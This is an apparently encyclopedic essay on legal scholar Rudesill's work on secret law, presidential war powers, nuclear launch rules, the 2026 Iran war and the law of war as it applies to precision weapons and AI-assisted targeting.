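A new example appeared in August 2018, when President Trump signed a classified order on military cyber operations, now known as National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. According to press reports, it replaced an Obama order and let commanders act with less review by other agencies. Rudesill wrote about the order that year and continued to write about cyber operations and legal secrecy. Officials soon spoke of the order in public, but the government did not publish the text. Members of Congress also had trouble getting it, and in the defense act for fiscal 2020 they required the White House to give the defense committees access to its memoranda on military cyber operations.

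Rudesill has also advised Senate committee staff on secret law. In January 2025, he called on Congress to act on a proposal by Koh, who had been dean of Yale Law School for part of Rudesill's time there. Koh's concern is broader than secrecy. In *The 21st Century National Security Constitution*, Koh (2023) argued that foreign relations law had largely become national security law and often served to justify presidents acting alone. He developed the argument in a book, whose aim Just Security described in a January 2025 interview as structural reform to restore the balance among Congress, the courts and the president. In his essay for a symposium on the book, Just Security's *National Security Resilience and Reform*, Koh distinguished resistance to illegal acts in Trump's second term from longer-term reform.

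Rudesill's rules are longer-term reforms, and Congress does not appear to have enacted any of them as a general rule. Some narrower laws do part of what he wanted. The USA Freedom Act requires the government to review the surveillance court's significant opinions for declassification and to publish as much of them as it can. Congress passed it in June 2015, before his article came out, mainly in response to Snowden's leaks. The defense act for fiscal 2018 requires the president to report to Congress on the legal basis for using military force and on any changes to it. The 2020 provision on cyber memoranda gave certain congressional committees some of the access he had called for, but only for one kind of order.

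## Presidential power over force, nuclear weapons and military technology

Article I of the Constitution lets Congress declare war, raise armies, maintain a navy and make rules for both, while Article II makes the president commander in chief. Scholars who favor Congress think a president needs its approval to start a war, except to repel an attack, and must obey its statutes on how to fight. Those who favor the president think the commander in chief decides when and how to use force, and that Congress can object mainly by withholding money or by impeachment. *Structuralism and the War Powers* separates the two sides by a narrower question, whether the power to declare war limits the president in advance at all. The executive branch has sometimes accepted that it does. In a 1994 opinion on sending troops to Haiti, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel assumed that this power set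 some limit, but did not define it.

### The land and naval forces clause

Rudesill has written most about whether Congress can use ordinary statutes to limit what a president does with the military. In *The Land and Naval Forces Clause* (2018), he bases Congress's power to do so on the Article I provision that lets it "make Rules for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces."

Lawyers agree that the clause covers the military's internal affairs, such as courts-martial and training. The Heritage Foundation's *The Military Regulations Clause* identifies it as the basis for nearly all the laws that organize and regulate the armed services. Rudesill argues that it contains a second power, over operations that affect people outside the military, at home or abroad. He calls the first power Internal Regulation and the second External Government.

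He first argues that "Government" should add something to "Regulation," because courts usually presume that every word in the Constitution has a purpose. Other clauses also pair words for different tasks, such as the power to "raise and support" armies. The closest parallel is the clause on state militias, which lets Congress organize, arm and discipline them, and separately lets it govern any part of them that is in federal service. Rudesill reads "governing" there as control over what the militia does in the field, and he thinks the word should mean the same for the army and navy.

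The history is more contested. The Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, gave Congress the power of making rules for the forces and "directing their operations." In 1787, the drafters of the Constitution kept Congress's rulemaking power but left out the power to direct operations. Supporters of presidential power conclude that this second power passed to the president and that Congress cannot limit it by statute. Rudesill answers that the Constitutional Convention rejected two plans that would have explicitly given it to the executive. He adds that a commander in chief had always been an officer under legislative control. George Washington's 1775 commission required him to follow the orders of the Continental Congress.

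An early Supreme Court case also supports his argument. During an undeclared naval war with France, Congress let the navy seize American ships sailing to French ports, but President John Adams also ordered it to seize ships coming from them. In 1804 the Court held that his order was invalid because it went beyond the statute. The justices did not cite the clause, but their decision is hard to reconcile with the view that Congress cannot limit military operations.

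The best-known defender of that view is John Yoo, a law professor who served in George W. Bush's Justice Department. Yoo argues that Congress cannot restrict by ordinary statute how the president uses the armed forces. Rudesill relies on a long historical study by David Barron and Martin Lederman, who found little evidence from the founding period for such a broad power. They found firm support only for a narrower rule, that Congress cannot put someone else at the head of the chain of command.

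Rudesill's evidence that Congress can limit operations is stronger than his evidence that this clause contains two powers. He acknowledges that dictionaries of the time defined "govern" and "regulate" in overlapping ways, and lawyers often used pairs of words to mean one thing. Similar wording appeared in the title of the army's 1775 rules, which were largely a disciplinary code. He found 556 references to the clause in the Congressional Record from 1789 to 1997, but Congress has cited it more often for internal matters than for operations. He claims only that his reading is reasonable, and most scholars accept on other grounds that statutes can bind the president.

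If he is right, the clause would give firmer support to several existing laws, including the ban on torture and the War Powers Resolution of 1973. The resolution requires presidents to notify Congress when they send forces into hostilities and to withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 in some cases, unless Congress approves. Most presidents since have disputed its constitutionality, though they have usually followed its reporting rules.

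The more damaging disputes over the War Powers Resolution have been about its meaning. The Clinton administration treated Congress's funding of the 1999 Kosovo campaign as approval to continue it, although funding does not count as approval under the resolution. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that the fighting in Libya was not intense enough to start the 60-day clock. A firmer constitutional basis would not have changed either outcome, because both administrations were arguing about the resolution's terms.

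### Rules for a nuclear launch

The president alone decides whether the United States uses nuclear weapons. According to Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020), this authority rests partly on statutes, including one that lets the president have weapons delivered to the military for whatever use he "deems necessary in the interest of national defense." Because Congress helped create this authority, it is harder to argue that Congress cannot change it.

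Rudesill (2021), in *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control*, proposed a law governing nuclear command. He estimated that the United States kept more than 500 long-range missiles on alert, with over 1,000 warheads. The launch system lets a president respond within minutes to an incoming attack, but that speed creates two dangers. A "rogue" president might order a strike without justification, and a "precipitous" one might order a strike before anyone had checked the facts, the law and the alternatives.

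His proposed Nuclear Forces Control Act is meant to limit nuclear use to two situations. In the first, an enemy nuclear attack has begun or is imminent. In the second, no attack is imminent. Officials would first compare nuclear and non-nuclear options, preferably through the National Security Council, and the president could use nuclear weapons only if other weapons would not be enough. In both situations, the president would also need authority from another law to use force.

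Suppose a hostile state moved warheads out of storage and US intelligence expected no launch for a week. The president would have time to ask whether conventional missiles could destroy the warheads. If they could, a nuclear strike would fall outside both situations. Rudesill thinks future nuclear decisions are more likely to resemble the planning of the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden than the response to a Cold War-style missile attack. He wants a statute because presidents can waive rules they make for themselves.

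Rudesill models his proposed nuclear law mainly on the covert action law. Before a secret operation abroad, the president must state in writing that it is necessary for identifiable foreign policy objectives, and must report it to the congressional intelligence committees. The law requires these steps without setting a standard for which operations are wise. Rudesill's proposal would not ban the United States from using nuclear weapons first, which he treats as a separate question. Bills introduced in 2017 by Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey would have gone further by requiring a declaration of war before a first strike.

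Opponents worry about deterrence, which depends on enemies believing that the United States can respond at once. Whitlark (2019) opposed limits on the president's launch authority, while accepting that the president has "near total autonomy" over it. Rudesill answers that his law would leave the president free to respond quickly to an attack.

A harder problem is deciding when an attack is imminent. A president determined to strike could claim that one was and skip the deliberation. Rudesill had predicted in 2018 that a president might use this argument to get around a ban on first use. Officers could tell from radar and satellite data whether missiles were in the air, but they would find it much harder to judge a claim that an enemy was about to launch. Rudesill concedes that no law is certain to stop a determined president, but he hopes his proposed law would give officers better grounds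 for resisting an impulsive or illegal order.

Launch rules do not address every nuclear risk. In Just Security's *Repairing and Strengthening Norms of Nuclear Restraint* (2022), Rudesill said that the rioters who attacked the Capitol on January 6, 2021 could not have launched a nuclear weapon but might have exposed classified information central to deterrence.

### A Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine

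In 2024 the *Ohio State Law Journal* published Rudesill's article on whether a president could strike Russia without Congress's approval if Russia used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Its title, *Striking Russia if Russia Nukes Ukraine: Presidential War Power Beyond its Outer Edge*, indicates he thought such a strike would exceed the president's power. His CV also lists a three-part series of shorter pieces on the subject, the last on alternatives to punitive military action. The analysis below applies a test he described in a 2026 interview about Iran, and his article may argue the point differently.

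In that interview, he said a president has constitutional authority to use force abroad if Congress authorizes it, if the president is repelling a sudden attack, or if the operation is too small to count as war.

Congress has not authorized force against Russia. Its 2001 and 2002 authorizations concerned the September 11 attackers and Iraq. The president's power to repel attacks does not clearly apply either, since Ukraine is not part of the United States and has no mutual defense treaty with it. That might change if the explosion killed American troops or if Russia was preparing to attack them. An attack on a NATO country would strengthen the president's position, but under the NATO treaty each member acts through its own constitutional process.

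The remaining possibility is an operation short of war. The Office of Legal Counsel asks whether an operation serves important national interests, and whether its expected nature, scope and duration keep it below the level of war. A president's best precedents are President Trump's 2017 and 2018 strikes on Syria, which he ordered without congressional approval to punish the Syrian government for using chemical weapons against its own people. A president might argue that one conventional strike on the Russian unit responsible would be no different.

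Unlike Syria, Russia could respond with nuclear weapons. The Office of Legal Counsel considered the risk of escalation in its opinion on the 2018 Syria strikes. A strike on Russian forces could start a nuclear war even if the president intended only one night of bombing. Under the office's test, a large attack would need congressional approval, and even a small one would be difficult to defend as something less than war.

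The opposing argument is that the commander in chief needs no prior approval. On this view, declaring war changes the legal relationship between countries, and the president can order troops to fight without a declaration. Congress can still refuse funding or impeach the president. Presidents have also used force without prior approval for decades, most notably in Korea in 1950, and Congress has usually accepted it. In the Russian case, Moscow might also doubt an American threat that depended on a vote in Congress, and a delayed response might encourage Russia to use a second weapon.

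Supporters of presidential power think the president may act until Congress stops him, while Rudesill thinks that if Congress has done nothing, the president must wait unless one of the other two grounds applies. They also disagree about past practice, which supporters treat as evidence of what the Constitution allows and Rudesill largely treats as drift away from the Constitution.

The case for a president acting alone is strongest when a strike might prevent a second nuclear attack within hours, and weaker for punishment, which can usually wait a few days. Congress declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor and passed the 2001 authorization three days after September 11. It can also approve force in advance, as it did in 1955 by authorizing President Eisenhower to defend Taiwan. A similar resolution on Ukraine would make an American threat more credible without leaving the decision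 to one person. If the president were considering a nuclear response, Rudesill's proposed launch law would probably require officials to consider conventional weapons first.

### The Iran war

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on February 28, 2026. Rudesill discussed the war, the Constitution and secret law on public radio on March 16, according to the Mershon Center's *Rudesill on NPR* (2026). He gave a fuller account in a WOSU interview at the end of March, *How does reaction to the Iran war compare to past conflicts* (2026).

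He said that none of the three grounds applied to Iran, because Congress had neither declared war nor passed an authorization, and Iran had not suddenly attacked the United States. He also considered the operation large enough to count as war. He asked listeners to imagine that al-Qaeda had killed the top layers of the American government in 2001, destroyed most of the air force and navy, and was still attacking every day three weeks later. He said nobody would deny that this was war, and he described the American campaign of more than 10,000 strikes as equivalent.

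His objection did not depend on the War Powers Resolution, whose 60-day limit was still about a month away. He compared the war unfavorably with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which he also considered a war of choice, because President George W. Bush had at least obtained approval from Congress. In his view, a president who could start a war of this size alone could start any war, unless Congress stopped it afterward.

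The Korean War is the best counterexample to his claim that this would be a large new step. Harry Truman fought a much bigger war for years without authorization from Congress. He was responding to an invasion of South Korea and had UN Security Council support, but neither replaces a vote in Congress under Rudesill's own test. Korea suggests that presidents had claimed this much power before, though it does not make the Iran war lawful.

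Rudesill also wondered whether the Justice Department had written a classified opinion defending the war, since it had not published a thorough one. He said he did not know.

The interviewer asked about President Trump's threats to destroy Iran's power plants and possibly the plants that make its drinking water. Rudesill explained that an attacker may sometimes hit facilities that serve both soldiers and civilians, but the rule of proportionality requires the attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. He thought many lawyers would see serious problems with cutting off electricity and water to a country of almost 100 million people to put pressure on its military.

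Rudesill did not expect courts to do much to enforce the law of war. He said armies follow it mainly because of their training, discipline and sense of honor, and he accused Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth of weakening that culture by sidelining military lawyers.

### Precision weapons and AI

Rudesill's interest in protecting civilians during war goes back to law school. *Precision War and Responsibility*, his 2007 student note in a law journal, dealt with new military technology and the duty of care in the law of war. The *Yale Journal of International Law* gave him its Young Scholars Award that year.

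Even when an attack would be proportionate, a separate duty of care requires its planners to take feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians, including in their choice of weapons. What is feasible depends partly on the weapons they have. If a commander can destroy a building with either a guided or an unguided bomb, and the guided one would spare the apartments next door, the law may require the guided one. A poorer army without guided bombs would not break the same rule by using what it had. The law does not generally require countries to buy the most accurate weapons, so better technology can leave richer armies with heavier duties.

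Part of this reasoning extends to AI-assisted targeting, though that extension should not be attributed to Rudesill. Such systems search images, intercepted messages and other data for possible targets, which a person may then approve. If a system can reliably warn that a building contains civilians, a commander who has time to check it should do so, just as the commander should use the guided bomb.

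A guided bomb mainly reduces the chance of missing the target, while an AI system may help choose the target. If the system mistakes a family home for a headquarters, a more accurate bomb will hit the home more reliably. Engineers can measure a bomb's accuracy on a test range, but it is much harder to measure how often an AI system identifies people correctly in a war, where the enemy hides and there may be no investigation afterward.

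AI also speeds up targeting, which can increase the number of mistakes even when the error rate falls. Suppose human analysts choose 100 targets and get 5 percent wrong, while analysts with AI choose 1,000 and get 2 percent wrong. The number of mistaken targets rises from 5 to 20. The duty to take precautions applies to each attack, so a lower error rate does not excuse a commander who approves targets too quickly to check them. AI can therefore increase what the law expects of a commander, but using it does not show that the commander took enough care.

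Rudesill's record on AI is very small. The only entry on his 2025 CV that names AI is a panel he chaired in March 2018. A 2025 panel with "alignment" in its title was about election law. His Moritz College of Law profile lists his main subjects as intelligence and secrecy, arms control and nuclear weapons, legislation, and practical training for professionals.

In his 2018 article on the land and naval forces clause, he lists "autonomous weapons systems that potentially think and kill on their own" among changes in the security environment, but he proposes no rules for them. Neither that passage nor the panel he chaired gives enough evidence to say what he thinks about military AI.

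In the same article, Rudesill describes how Congress used a series of annual defense acts to confirm that the military could conduct offensive cyber operations, apply the law of armed conflict to them, and require reports on certain operations within 48 hours. He considers the land and naval forces clause the best constitutional basis for these rules. If he is right, Congress could use the same power to regulate autonomous weapons, though he does not make that argument in the article.
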